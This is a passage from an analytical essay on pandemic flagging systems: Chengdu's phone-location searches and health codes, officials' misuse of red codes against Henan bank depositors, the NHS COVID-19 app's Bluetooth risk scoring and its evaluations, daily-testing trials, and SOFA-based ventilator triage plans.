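| Search | People flagged | Infections reported | Infections per 100,000 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, to 7 November | 82,000 | 14 | 17 |
| Second, to 11 November | Nearly 200,000 | 12 | 6 |
| Third and fourth | About 170,000 | None or one | Under 1 |
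| All four | Over 450,000 | 27 | 6 |

Overall, about one flagged person in 16,700 was infected, a positive predictive value of 0.006%, against a few per cent for Israel's tool. The rule did pick out people at higher risk. By mid-November Chengdu had 41 patients in isolation or treatment, or about one resident in 490,000, so a flagged person was roughly 30 times as likely to be infected as the average resident. The predictive value was low because so few people in the city were infected.

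The health code system could miss people known to have been exposed. Kristen Ng, a musician, had to spend 14 days in a quarantine hotel because contact tracers found that a patient had attended the same film screening. Her code stayed green, although at least five of her friends received yellow codes.

### Phone data or mass testing

Li and colleagues defend the method by comparing it with earlier measures in Chinese cities. In July 2021, after three new cases, the authorities in Zhangjiajie sealed off the whole city, including about 11,900 tourists. Chengdu confined only companions and close contacts, and declared its outbreak over on 24 November, three weeks after it began. Jin Dongyan, a virologist at the University of Hong Kong, similarly told China Daily that the method might not be ideal but could be better than testing an entire city.

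If all 450,000 companions spent three days at home, they lost 1.35 million days in total. Confining 20 million people for one day would lose about fifteen times as many. Anyone who believes that the phone search spared Chengdu even one day of lockdown should therefore prefer the search.

Whether it did so is much harder to establish, because Chengdu used both phone data and mass testing. By 5 November the authorities had begun testing every resident of 13 subdistricts, sampling 20% to 30% of teachers and service workers, and registering people in all 3,039 of the city's neighbourhoods. More than 10,000 people were already in home quarantine. That same week officials tested 30,000 visitors at an enormous shopping and entertainment centre, and Free Malaysia Today's *Chinese city mass tests 30,000 for Covid at mega centre* (2021) reported that every result was negative. Some visitors had left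 without permission, and the authorities used tracking services to find and test them too. Li and colleagues themselves cite later rounds of citywide testing, which found no infections, as proof that the outbreak was over.

The pattern of infection also suggests that a narrower search would have found many of the patients. Global Times' *One COVID-19 patient in Southwest China's Sichuan infects 13 others* (2021) reported that a 37-year-old man had infected his wife, daughter and parents-in-law, four colleagues and five neighbours in his building. These 13 were more than half of the 23 cases known at the time. An interviewer would have asked about the family and the office, and testing one building would have found the neighbours. The phone search would also have flagged all 13. If they are all among the 27, the phone search was needed to find at most 14.

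The phone search may not have found all of the first 14 infections. Li and colleagues write that these came "from the Chengdu population", which could include people whom interviewers or fever clinics had found. They do not report how many patients the phone search alone detected, the figure Israeli critics used to compare their country's tool with interviews. Very likely, ordinary tracing and testing around known patients found most of the infections, and the phone search sped up detection in the first few days, when speed matters most.

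Li and colleagues concede that one outbreak in one city cannot prove that the method works. It also needs good phone coverage, which basements and tunnels lack, and it depends on the health codes to narrow the search and to stop people from evading it by switching off their phones. Too many companions would exhaust the staff who have to test and feed them. They therefore recommend the method only as a supplement to interviews, either early in an outbreak or once it is nearly under control. Chengdu reached the method's limit the following year. On 1 September 2022, after reporting 157 new local infections, the city locked down all 21.2 million residents, according to DW's *China puts major city under COVID lockdown* (2022).

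The rule also had little research behind it. *Estimating the contribution of setting-specific contacts to SARS-CoV-2 transmission* (Wang, Yang and colleagues) notes that scientists had seldom studied how much being in the same place at the same time contributes to actual transmission, because nobody had tested contacts systematically. Its data come from Beijing in 2022, after cities had adopted the rule.

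### Why officials flagged so many people

Chengdu confined 16,700 people for each infected person it found, which implies a very low threshold for action. This makes sense only if the benefit of finding that person is at least 16,700 times the harm of needlessly confining someone for a few days. It could be, if the search helped avoid a lockdown. At three days each, those people lose about 50,000 days, while a one-day lockdown of the city takes 20 million. If missing one infected person had more than a 1 in 400 chance of leading to such a lockdown, the search prevented more days of confinement than it caused. However, the lockdown was itself a government policy, so much of the benefit that justified the search was avoiding what the same government would otherwise have done.

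Officials choosing a threshold had personal reasons to set it even lower. Thornton writes that local authorities faced sanctions if they appeared to be "lying flat", or giving up on the national policy of eliminating every outbreak. Officials seldom lost their jobs for confining healthy people, but a missed case could end their careers. An official's own C in the threshold formula was therefore close to zero, and so was the threshold, however much confinement harmed residents.

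Each layer of government could also add its own precautions, a habit Chinese critics call "adding weight at every level". If five departments could each turn a code yellow, and each wrongly flagged 1% of residents independently of the others, together they would wrongly flag 4.9%.

Beijing sent mixed signals about how strictly local officials should control the epidemic. In October 2022 the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, ran editorials warning them not to relax. On 5 November, at a briefing whose transcript the Zhengzhou government published, national officials condemned localities for excessive measures, such as using codes and pop-up messages to restrict travel. They named Zhengzhou as one source of complaints.

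A week later the national government began to weigh the burden of confining healthy people. Fujian Daily's *什么是“社会面清零”* (2022) reports that the government stopped tracing the contacts of contacts, of whom only 3.1 in 100,000 had tested positive, and abolished "medium-risk" zones, where the rate was 3 in 100,000. Officials explained that such low rates did not justify controlling so many people. By that reasoning, Chengdu's third and fourth searches a year earlier, which found fewer than one infection per 100,000 people flagged, would have been hard to defend. But the earlier restrictions had a better chance of stopping an outbreak completely, because the Delta variant of 2021 spread less easily than the Omicron variant of 2022.

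### Codes that changed without a reason

Few people whose codes changed learned why. Yu and colleagues found that the officials who ran the system often knew no more than the users who called them. One student returned from a holiday on Dong'ao island, near Macau, with a travel record that wrongly showed a visit to Macau and would have kept the student out of university. Three friends on the same trip had no such error. The student worked out what had gone wrong and persuaded officials to correct it, which Yu and colleagues consider lucky. Their evidence probably over-represents bad experiences, since people with green codes had little reason to write about them, but it is still useful for showing what went wrong and what people tried.

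Hangzhou gave out more than 300,000 red codes when it introduced its health code. A Zhihu user wrote that over 30,000 people had already appealed. In *China's Covid-19 health code*, Zhang reports that William Wei tried to enter a Beijing park for a run and saw a warning that he might have crossed paths with somebody at risk and could be legally responsible if the outbreak spread because of him. He signed forms about his movements, took a test and got his normal status back, but never found out what had triggered the warning.

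In *Red, Yellow, Green*, Tao, Zhao and Zeuthen describe their own attempts to reverse such changes in 2022. In Shenzhen, Zhao received a negative test result at about two in the morning and a yellow code at about four. Many neighbours had the same experience, and a worker at the testing station suggested that the district did not want people to go out. Zhao's mother's yellow code had once turned green two hours after a new test, before the result was ready, so the colour in that case evidently depended on taking a test and not on the result.

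In Changsha that October, Tao's friend Jing received a message saying she had been in space-time contact with a patient at a quarantine hotel. She had never been near the hotel, and Tao, who had travelled with her, received no message. Jing filed a complaint through an app and waited 50 minutes for a helpline operator, who told her the system was under maintenance. The district disease-control centre sent her to the neighbourhood office, where staff refused to forward her complaint unless she had a ticket to leave the city that day. One of them admitted that the flag might be a mistake, but explained that many departments could turn a code yellow and the office had no power to cancel one. Jing went back the next day, another request went to the district, and her code turned green within seconds.

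Reversing the flag took seconds once somebody with access agreed to do it. Nearly all the delay came from finding that person and from a rule that only urgent cases should be answered. Some people evaded the restrictions instead of seeking a reversal. When a guard stopped Tao at a mall's main entrance because of an earlier yellow code, she went in through a clothes shop.

### Zhengzhou, June 2022

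On 18 April 2022 four rural banks in Henan province stopped online withdrawals, blaming a system upgrade, while police investigated a shareholder. Depositors from across China travelled to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to demand their savings. In the second week of June, as another group prepared to protest, their health codes turned red.

Zhengzhou's Communist Party discipline commission counted 1,317 depositors with red codes. Zhang's *China officials who abused health codes to stop bank protests punished* reports that 446 of them had reached the city and the other 871 were unable to travel there. Many had scanned a Zhengzhou barcode from home. In Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga*, one woman said the codes of four relatives registered in the same household had also turned red.

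On 22 June the commission announced that Feng Xianbin, who ran the social management department of the city's epidemic headquarters, and his deputy, Zhang Linlin, had decided on the red codes without authorisation and ordered three others to carry out the decision. Feng lost his post and his party position, and Zhang Linlin was demoted. The commission also disciplined the other three, who included the head of the city's department for "stability maintenance", the Chinese term for preventing unrest, and an employee of its data bureau. These were party and administrative penalties, and Chen Zhi, a lawyer in Shanghai, said legal liability would depend on a further investigation. The commission did not explain in its announcement how the officials had obtained the names of the banks' customers.

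Officials in Zhengzhou entered a list of people they wanted to keep away into a system that guards and police across the country would obey. The depositors were therefore a different kind of error from Chengdu's space-time companions, who were flagged by a rule meant to detect infection, though nearly all of them turned out to be uninfected. More accurate location data or a higher threshold would not have helped the depositors, because the officials' decision did not depend on any estimate of risk. The useful safeguards would have been limits on who could change a colour by hand, a record of each change, and a duty to give the reason to the person affected. Police suspected the Israeli contractor of exploiting much the same weakness to send his former partner false quarantine texts, though he apparently acted alone and out of a private grudge.

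A red code looks the same on the phone whether it results from an error or from misuse. Codes had been changing without explanation for two years, so another red one was not unusual, which helped hide the scheme. The depositors uncovered it because there were over a thousand of them, they had an obvious thing in common, and they compared their experiences online. A single target's case would have looked like that of the man in Tianjin. The woman with four affected relatives said that their codes turned green on the day the story received heavy press coverage.

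### The codes turn red again

On 7 July, two weeks after the punishments, some depositors' codes turned red again. Feng's *Health Codes of Depositors at Henan's Rural Banks Mysteriously Turn Red Again* (2022) reports about ten cases, all outside Henan, in which depositors' phones showed a message that the province rated their health risk as high. One of them, Liang Zhen, had stayed at home in Jinan since returning from Zhengzhou. For *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022), Sixth Tone spoke to Jia Mei, a homemaker in Shandong province, whose code turned green within minutes of a call to Zhengzhou's hotline. A depositor in Shenzhen said the authorities there had taken him to a central quarantine site because of his red code.

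Zhengzhou's data bureau blamed technical problems during an upgrade the night before. A random fault would not single out customers of four small banks, and one depositor said that around 400 of them had planned to arrive in the city that day. But an upgrade could have restored the list from June, when the same thing had happened to both Liang and Jia. The known facts fit a second deliberate act and a careless restoration about equally well. Either way, removing the officials had not ensured that the names were gone from the system. The *People's Daily* called for severe punishment and argued that quietly correcting the mistake did not settle the matter.

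Localities began dropping health-code checks in December 2022, as China's State Council (2022) confirmed at a briefing on December 8. In March 2023, Wuxi destroyed a billion items of pandemic data in front of an auditor and a notary. According to Thornton, few other places have done the same. Guangdong replaced its health code with a residence code linked to each person's identity number and address. The new code is compulsory for registered residents, migrants and foreigners, who use it to enter libraries and hospitals. Thornton warns that officials could easily use it to keep out anyone they choose.

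## The NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales

The NHS COVID-19 app used Bluetooth signals between phones to estimate contact, notify users in England and Wales of possible exposure, and advise them to stay at home. Only the user saw the warning, and the developers built the app so that the state never learned whom it had warned. In China, by contrast, a guard could read the colour of a resident's health code, and the Israeli police received the details of everyone the Shin Bet had flagged. The app's privacy helped persuade millions of people to install it, but also made its warnings almost impossible to enforce.

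*Witness Statement of Simon Thompson* (Thompson, 2025) describes how the app's design came about. Thompson ran the app from June to October 2020. In May, the government had tested an earlier version on the Isle of Wight that sent data to a central server for matching. The data protection regulator had concerns about that version, and on 18 June the health secretary switched to a tool from Google and Apple that did the matching on users' own phones. The second app went live on 24 September.

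### From a Bluetooth signal to a notification

Phones with the app broadcast random codes over Bluetooth and stored the codes they received from nearby phones for several days. A user who tested positive could agree to share their codes, which went onto a list that all the other phones downloaded. If a phone had stored one of the listed codes, it calculated how risky the encounter had been.

A phone estimates its distance from another phone by how much the Bluetooth signal weakens between them, since a weaker signal usually means a greater distance. A body or a handbag between the phones also weakens the signal, so two people sitting back to back can seem far apart. Metal surfaces reflect the signal, so strangers at opposite ends of a bus can seem close.

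The phone then combined the estimated distance with the length of the encounter and how infectious the patient was likely to have been that day, given when their symptoms began. In outline, each stretch of the encounter contributed

minutes × distance weight × infectiousness weight

to a risk score, and a score above a cut-off triggered the notification. Officials set the cut-off to correspond roughly to 15 minutes within two metres.

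A score and a fixed rule can agree on the standard case and still differ on others, as the next table shows with invented weights. The distance weight is 1 at two metres and falls with the square of the distance. The infectiousness weight is 1 on the patient's most infectious days and 0.4 on other days. The cut-off is 15.

| Encounter | Score | Result with the score | Result with a rule of 2 metres and 15 minutes |
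|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes at 2 metres, worst day | 15 | Notified | Flagged |
| 60 minutes at 4 metres, worst day | 15 | Notified | Not flagged |
| 5 minutes at 1 metre, worst day | 20 | Notified | Not flagged |
| 20 minutes at 2 metres, other day | 8 | Not notified | Flagged |

The app's score made it possible to compare a long evening across a large room with a short face-to-face conversation, which the Israeli rule did not. But the app still reduced the score to a yes or no, and users saw only that result.

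Thompson reports that the team, advised by Mark Briers of the Alan Turing Institute, reached an "area under the curve" of about 0.85. This is the probability that a randomly chosen close contact gets a higher score than a randomly chosen contact who was not close. Thompson calls the result excellent, but if the scores of both groups follow bell curves of the same width, a cut-off that catches 80% of close contacts also catches about 27% of the others. Most phones that come within Bluetooth range of a patient are not close, so 27% of those can be a large number. Thompson notes that the measure is most useful when the two groups are of similar size, and outside a laboratory they are not.

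Some of the app's false positives were people who had never been exposed, such as a neighbour on the other side of a thin wall. Walls weaken Bluetooth signals but do not affect phone-location tracing, which gives the app an advantage, though the signal is not always weakened enough to prevent a false alert. The check-in feature, for which users scanned a poster at the door of a pub or shop, was another source of error. The app checked users out automatically at midnight, so some feared it would tell them to quarantine because of a patient who had arrived after they left. The team removed the word "midnight" from the app and explained that check-in alerts were for information, not for sending people home.

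### Advice from the app, orders from Test and Trace

From 28 September 2020, four days after the app's launch, people in England had a legal duty to stay at home if told to by NHS Test and Trace, the government service whose staff interviewed patients and phoned their contacts. Fines started at £1,000 and rose to £10,000 for repeat offences. The regulations did not cover people notified only by the app, so for them the same instruction to stay at home for 14 days (10 from that December) was advice.

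The plainest reason the app's alerts carried no legal duty to isolate is that nobody could have enforced one. Test and Trace had the names of the people it phoned, but the app's matches existed only on users' phones, so the police could not have known whom to fine for ignoring an alert.

Making notifications legally binding would also have discouraged people from using the app. Its ethics advisory board had adopted the principle that people should be free to choose whether to install it and to delete it at any time. A trial in Newham, a diverse borough in east London, found that privacy concerns and distrust of the government were among the main barriers to installing it. If a notification had carried a possible £1,000 fine, the easiest way to avoid the fine would have been not to have the app, which could not detect the contacts of anyone who had deleted it.

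*The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 app* (Wymant et al., *Nature*, 2021) found that people notified by the app later tested positive at a similar rate to close contacts found by human tracers. The strength of the evidence therefore does not explain why Test and Trace ordered people to isolate while the app only advised it. Two people with the same chance of being infected could have different legal duties, depending on which part of the system reached them first. Under the threshold formula, advice needs less evidence than an order because it does less harm to someone uninfected, so the app's advice is easier to defend than Test and Trace's orders.

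Because the notifications were advisory, users also did not have to win an appeal to avoid quarantine. "A", the Israeli office worker, had to persuade a ministry that she had never met the patient, while a British user who had spent the day alone at home could disregard the notification. Thompson recalls that users asked for a way to reset the app's quarantine countdown by hand. The team refused because people might use it to leave quarantine early, but anyone could remove the countdown by deleting the app's data.

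Wrong notifications harmed the people who took them seriously. *Perceptions of the Agency and Responsibility of the NHS COVID-19 App*, a study of Twitter posts, reports that users complained of incorrect alerts and that ten days at home affected their income and well-being. Until December 2020, low-paid workers in England could claim a £500 support payment if Test and Trace had told them to quarantine, but not if the app had.

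### How many cases the app prevented

The study by Wymant and colleagues is the main evaluation of the app's effect. It covers the app's launch to the end of December 2020, when about 16.5 million people, or 28% of the population, used the app regularly. The app sent 1.7 million notifications, or 4.2 for each patient who agreed to share their codes, and 6% of the people notified later tested positive, according to the summary of the study in *The role of digital tools and emerging devices in COVID-19 contact tracing* (Unim, Zile-Velika and colleagues, 2024).

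The 95% confidence interval for the 6% is 5.96% to 6.09%, which is narrow because the numbers are so large. The 6% leaves out infected people who never took a test, so the true share was probably higher. That share was still very likely a small minority, and most of the others were false positives, either never exposed or exposed but not infected.

Wymant and colleagues then estimated how many cases the app had prevented, using two methods. The first was a model based on the number of people notified, the share of them who were infected, and assumptions about how strictly notified people stayed at home and how many people each infected person would otherwise have infected, including later links in the chain. The second compared neighbouring local authorities that were similar in other respects but had different numbers of app users, without using the notification data. If the app worked,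 the areas with more users should have had fewer cases.

| Method | Cases averted | Range | Fewer cases for each extra percentage point of uptake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model of notifications | 284,000 | 108,000–450,000 | 0.8% |
| Comparison of matched areas | 594,000 | 317,000–914,000 | 2.3% |

The ranges overlap between 317,000 and 450,000. The comparison of areas probably gives the higher estimate partly because it includes the effects of anything associated with using the app. Some of these effects come from the app itself, such as its help with booking a test, but people who install a health app may also be more careful in other ways. Matching areas on factors like wealth reduces this problem without removing it. The model, by contrast, counts only the effects its assumptions include. Nobody randomised who got the app, so neither estimate is as secure as a trial result. Still, both methods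 found a substantial effect despite their different weaknesses, which is good evidence that there was one. Thompson also reports that the app's estimated effect grew after an update to the notification system in late October 2020, which is hard to explain by users' caution alone.

The 6% figure implies that about 1.6 million people received a notification and had no confirmed infection. That is 5.6 people for each case averted according to the model, or 2.7 according to the comparison of areas. The equivalent figure for Israel's tool, under the health ministry's assumptions, was about 18 for each infection prevented, so the British app looks at least three times as efficient.

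Most of that gap comes from the assumptions. The Israeli ministry counted one prevented infection for each patient found, while Wymant and colleagues credit the app with 2.8 to 5.8 for each notified person who tested positive, because infections were multiplying in the autumn of 2020. Under the Israeli assumption, the app notified about 16 people with no confirmed infection for each infection it prevented. The two tools identified infected people about equally well. The main difference is that hundreds of thousands of Israelis entered quarantine under threat of a fine, because of a match they could not see, while British users had a choice.

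Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues (2023), in *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales*, extended the work to the app's first year. They estimated that the app's contact tracing averted about a million cases and 9,600 deaths (range 4,600 to 13,000). Thompson repeats the figure of 9,600 deaths to the inquiry without the range.

The app missed far more contacts than it found. Both people in an encounter had to be using it, so with 28% of the population as users it could register only about 8% of encounters (0.28 × 0.28) if people mixed at random, leaving the other 92% as potential false negatives. For the same reason, each extra user added more than the last. Uptake was nonetheless high by international standards. The Swiss app found 0.24 contacts per patient, according to Unim and colleagues. *Automated Exposure Notification for COVID-19*, a review, cites a Zurich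 study in which the Swiss app led to only 5% as many quarantine instructions as manual contact tracing did, but 17% of the recipients tested positive. *The epidemiological impact of the Canadian COVID Alert app* estimates that Canada's app prevented at most 10,894 infections in six provinces between March and July 2021.

### Where the cut-off should have been

When the app was launched, the contact threshold of two metres and fifteen minutes was a convention with little evidence behind it. In *Digital proximity tracing on empirical contact networks for pandemic control*, Cencetti, Santin and colleagues (2021) tested different thresholds by simulating the spread of a virus through a month of Bluetooth contacts recorded by the phones of 706 students in Copenhagen. Looser quarantine rules controlled the virus better but quarantined many uninfected students. The best compromise was to count only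 contacts longer than 15 to 20 minutes and closer than two to three metres, which broadly supported the convention. Tracing the contacts of contacts as well achieved little.

But Cencetti and colleagues had to assume how the risk of infection varied with time and distance, and they say there was little evidence for this either. The app itself provided the evidence. In *Digital measurement of SARS-CoV-2 transmission risk from 7 million contacts*, published in *Nature* in December 2023, Luca Ferretti and colleagues used data that phones had sent in without names to compare the risk scores of seven million notified people with whether they later reported a positive test.

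The probability of a confirmed infection rose steadily with the app's risk score. A long exposure at a distance carried about the same risk as a short one close up, as the scoring assumed. Duration mattered most, with the probability initially rising by about 1.1 percentage points per hour of exposure and continuing to rise over several days.

People just over the app's notification cut-off had very little chance of having caught the virus. The typical notified exposure lasted 0.7 hours, which at 1.1 percentage points an hour is a risk of about 0.8%. Someone who had spent six hours with the infected person had a risk of perhaps 6% and received the same advice. Household members made up about 6% of contacts and 40% of infections, so their risk was roughly ten times that of other contacts, and they were the least likely to need an app to tell them they had been exposed.

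The government could have used the risk score to vary its advice, rather than only to decide whom to quarantine. Ferretti and colleagues found that three quarters of exposures lasted less than 1.6 hours, while three quarters of transmissions came from exposures of more than 1.4 hours. If the government had quarantined only contacts exposed for longer than about an hour and a half, and advised the rest to take tests and be careful, it could have spared about three quarters of the people notified from quarantine, or more than five million of the seven million. About a quarter of the infected contacts would then have received the milder advice. Some of them would have gone out and infected others, though tests would have identified many before they did.

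The calculation is rough. It treats duration as the whole score, and many of the seven million did not have to quarantine anyway, because the rules changed while the data were coming in. It also uses knowledge that nobody had in September 2020, but Ferretti and colleagues argue that, with preparation, the same analysis could be ready within weeks of a new pathogen's appearance. The government was receiving the data that would have shown how to grade the response throughout this period.

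### July 2021

In the summer of 2021 the Delta variant spread quickly through a partly vaccinated population, and on 19 July England lifted most of its remaining restrictions on social life. The app sent so many notifications that newspapers called the surge the "pingdemic".

| Week in July 2021 ending | App notifications, England and Wales |
|---|---|
| 7 July | 530,126 |
| 14 July | 618,903 |
| 21 July | 689,313 |
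| 28 July | 395,369 |

Supermarkets, food depots, car plants and refuse services reported staff shortages, and some shops closed. Employers and some politicians called for a less sensitive app. On 20 July a business minister, Paul Scully, said that notified people should make an informed decision about whether to stay at home. This was a fair statement of the law, but Downing Street promptly contradicted him and said it was crucial that they stay at home. The government had relied for ten months on people treating the advice as an order.

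The app was not obviously doing anything wrong, since the number of notifications depends on how many patients share their codes and how many people each of them has met, and both had risen sharply. But each quarantine now had less value. Most adults had by then had at least one dose of a vaccine, which lowered their chance of catching the virus and of going to hospital if they did. Notifying people at the same score as in December 2020 therefore meant asking them to make the same sacrifice for a smaller benefit.

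The government responded mostly by changing who had to act on a notification. On 22 July it allowed named, fully vaccinated workers in critical sectors to go to work despite being contacts, and set up daily testing at food distribution sites. Fully vaccinated adults and everyone under 18 no longer had to quarantine as contacts from 7 August in Wales and 16 August in England.

The government also changed the app once, on 2 August 2021. When a patient without symptoms tested positive, the app had previously notified people they had met in the five days before the test, but after the update it went back only two days. If the patient had met people at an even rate, this removed up to 60% of the contacts from before the test. The score needed to trigger a notification stayed the same, as the government explicitly confirmed. The developers had lowered that cut-off in the October 2020 update, which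 made the app notify more people, and they did not raise it again in July 2021.

The update cannot have ended the surge in notifications, because they had already dropped by 43% in the last week of July. Confirmed cases had begun to fall in mid-July. Some users had also deleted the app or switched off its contact tracing, but the app kept no names, so nobody could contact these users to ask for their reasons.

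### Daily tests in place of quarantine

On 18 July, at the height of the surge, Test and Trace contacted the prime minister, Boris Johnson, and the chancellor, Rishi Sunak, because the health secretary had tested positive. Downing Street announced that both would join a pilot scheme in which contacts tested daily and kept working. The announcement caused an outcry because hardly anyone else had that option, and within hours both men said they would quarantine after all. The scheme itself was sound. One large trial of daily testing, in schools, had ended in June, and another, in the wider population, was still under way.

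Daily testing could spare most notified people from quarantine. Of every 100 people notified, about 94 have no confirmed infection, and a ten-day quarantine would keep them at home for a combined 940 days. If they instead took a rapid test every day for a week, and the test gave a false positive once in a thousand times, on average fewer than one of the 94 would get a false positive during the week. The risk is that some of the other six would go out on a day when the test missed their infection.

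Bernadette Young and colleagues compared daily testing with quarantine in a trial at English secondary schools and colleges, published in *The Lancet* in 2021. They randomly assigned 201 schools to one of two policies between April and June 2021. In 99 schools, pupils and staff who had been in contact with a case at school quarantined for ten days, as the rules then required. In the other 102, contacts could keep coming to school as long as they tested negative each day for a week. The researchers wanted to know whether daily testing was "non-inferior", meaning that it would not increase infections by more than a margin fixed in advance, in this case 50%.

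Symptomatic infections ran at 59.1 per 100,000 people a week in the quarantine schools and 61.8 in the testing schools. After adjustment the ratio was 0.96, with a confidence interval of 0.75 to 1.22, so the trial ruled out a 50% increase with testing but not a 20% one. COVID-related absence was 1.62% of school days with quarantine and 1.34% with testing, but this difference could have been due to chance. One reason the gain was unclear is that only 42% of the contacts in the testing schools took part. The trial shows that schools could offer testing as an alternative to quarantine without much risk, but it is weaker evidence of what would happen if every contact chose testing.

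Nicola Love and colleagues studied adults in the wider population in a trial published in *The Lancet Respiratory Medicine* in 2022. Between 29 April and 28 July 2021, they enrolled 54,923 contacts of confirmed cases. One group quarantined for ten days. The other group took a rapid test each morning for seven days, and each negative result let them leave home for essential activities for 24 hours. The main outcome was how many people the infected participants went on to infect.

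| | Quarantine | Daily testing |
|---|---|---|
| Participants with a final assignment | 23,500 | 26,123 |
| Participants who tested positive | 10.1% | 8.9% |
| Infected among the contacts of those participants (adjusted) | 7.5% | 6.3% |

The non-inferiority margin was 1.9 percentage points, and daily testing came out 1.2 points better, with an interval from 0.2 to 2.3 points better. One possible explanation for why people who were allowed out infected fewer others than people who were not is that many people do not keep to a ten-day quarantine, but do stay at home when that morning's test is positive.

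The participants were volunteers, though, and people who agree to test themselves every day are probably more careful than average. They could leave home only for essential activities, so the trial does not show that contacts could safely have gone back to normal life. Both trials took place before the Omicron variant, which spreads faster. Even so, daily testing was a milder alternative to quarantine that worked about as well, at least for people willing to do it. An authority that fines contacts for leaving home should then have to show that quarantine improves on daily testing by enough to justify the extra restriction.

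The results changed policy slowly. From 14 December 2021, the government advised fully vaccinated contacts in England, who had been exempt from quarantine for four months, to test daily for a week. Unvaccinated adult contacts still had to stay at home for ten days. That legal duty ended in England on 24 February 2022, and the government closed the app in April 2023.

### The Covid-19 Inquiry

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Test, trace and isolate (Module 7) Report* (2026), published on 19 November, covers testing, tracing and isolation in all four UK nations from January 2020 to June 2022. According to Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry*, the inquiry, led by retired judge Heather Hallett, found that the country had been badly unprepared and that people who had to stay at home received too little financial and practical support. It also found that people with poor access to technology had trouble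 using the apps. According to Thompson, about 80% of the smartphones in use could run the app, and Apple and Google's tool excluded iPhones older than the 6S, which dates from 2015.

Hallett made nine recommendations, including a single test, trace and isolate system for the whole UK, with reliable financial support. The support matters because even an accurate warning is of no use if the infected person who receives it cannot afford to stay at home.

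Hallett also criticised how poorly the government had collected data and evaluated its own measures. The Association of Directors of Public Health, whose members run public health for local councils, agreed, and asked that the health service and councils routinely share detailed local data, down to the postcode (De Souza, 2026, *ADPH responds to Covid-19 Public Inquiry Report on Module 7*).

Unlike Israel's tool, which had everyone's identity card number, the app asked at launch only for the first part of a user's postcode. Thompson's first lesson for a future pandemic is that people will not install such an app unless they are confident about their privacy. Privacy and the need for data conflict less than they seem to. Ferretti and colleagues used seven million anonymous records to measure how risk rose with exposure, and Israel's ministry published less than this about its own tool. But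 anonymous data could not help a local director find the streets where people were ignoring their notifications, or learn whether they did so because they could not afford to stay at home.

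## Triage scores and access to ventilators

A patient who cannot breathe unaided has no alternative if the hospital gives its last ventilator to someone else, whereas an app user in England who doubted a warning could take a test or ignore the advice. In early 2020 many hospitals expected to have to choose which patients would get ventilators, and American states and hospitals wrote or revised plans for this, called crisis standards of care. Under these plans, hospitals in a shortage would rank patients by chance of survival instead of treating them in order of arrival. Most plans estimated that chance using the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), a triage score that grades the failure of six organ systems.

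A false positive here is a patient whom the score wrongly marks as unlikely to survive treatment, and a false negative is one with a good score who dies despite the ventilator.

### From six organs to a place in the queue

European intensive-care specialists devised SOFA in 1994 to describe the severity of organ failure in patients with sepsis, according to *SOFA score performs worse than age for predicting mortality*. Researchers later used it to predict who would die. Staff measure oxygen in the blood, consciousness, blood pressure, platelets (which help blood to clot), and two waste products, creatinine for the kidneys and bilirubin for the liver. Each of these six measurements gets 0 to 4 points, so the total runs from 0 to 24, with higher totals for sicker patients. The score is a simple sum and does not learn from past patients. If a test hasn't been run, hospitals and researchers usually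 count that organ as healthy.

The plans then sort the totals into tiers. Miller, Han and colleagues (2021) compared three widely copied systems in *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*. They used records of 111,885 intensive-care stays in 118 American hospitals in 2014 and 2015. The survival figures below combine their counts for Black and white patients, the only groups they included.

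| SOFA score | New York | Pennsylvania | Maryland | Share who survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | First | First | First | 96% |
| 6–7 | First | Second | First | 89% |
| 8 | Second | Second | First | 84% |
| 9–11 | Second | Third | Second | 76% |
| 12–14 | Last | Last | Third | 56% |
| 15 or more | Last | Last | Last | 33% |

Survival falls steadily as the SOFA score rises. But about half the patients in New York's last tier, those with a score of 12 or more, survived. If the hospitals had refused care in all 4,403 of these stays, they would have refused it to some 2,200 patients who survived with it. The records predate COVID-19, and only about a third of the patients were on ventilators.

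New York's 2015 plan has the most detailed instructions for what happens next. Staff first exclude patients who are almost certain to die, such as some whose hearts have stopped repeatedly. They sort the others into red, yellow and blue groups by SOFA score and hand out ventilators in that order, drawing lots within a colour if there are too few. Each patient who gets a ventilator has it for a trial period. Staff recalculate the score on day 2, day 5 and every two days after that, and a patient who has not improved enough can drop to blue and lose the ventilator.

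Other plans adjust the ranking for things SOFA does not measure. *Simulating crisis triage* (Walsh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a University of Pittsburgh plan that adds four points to a patient's tier number for a severe chronic illness. It subtracts a point for essential workers and another for people from disadvantaged neighbourhoods. A University of California plan subtracts two points for pregnancy and exempts critical care workers from triage for their first three days.

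### Where the plans took effect

By May 2020, 26 US states had published detailed ventilator protocols, according to *Variation in Ventilator Allocation Guidelines by US State*, but almost none were used to decide who got a ventilator. Only Arizona and New Mexico formally declared crisis standards that allowed hospitals to ration ventilators, according to the National Academy of Medicine's *Crisis Standards of Care and COVID-19*. Both states left the decision to the hospitals, and apparently none of them rationed ventilators.

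The Academy's count leaves out Idaho. The Idaho Department of Health and Welfare (2021) extended crisis standards from the north to the whole state on 16 September 2021, because COVID-19 patients had overwhelmed the hospitals. Western Today's *Crisis standards activated for southern Idaho health systems* reports that the standards ended by December, but that officials activated them again in 18 southern counties the following winter. Activation allowed hospitals to ration care but did not require it. *Simulation of New York City's Ventilator Allocation Guideline* (Walsh, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) reports one case of ventilator rationing in New York City in the spring of 2020, which followed the state's guideline.

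Informal rationing was more common. The Academy's experts heard in confidence of many doctors who had decided alone not to offer a ventilator to someone who would normally have received one. Some relied on early reports that nearly all older COVID-19 patients died, which later data showed to be too pessimistic, especially for people in their sixties. Others thought their hospital was short of ventilators. One of these doctors learned barely in time that the state had just delivered several.

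Doctors who allocated ventilators without a triage score left no predictions to check, so nobody can measure how often they were wrong. That is a good reason to want a written rule, provided it predicts survival reasonably well.

### What a weak score does to 100 patients

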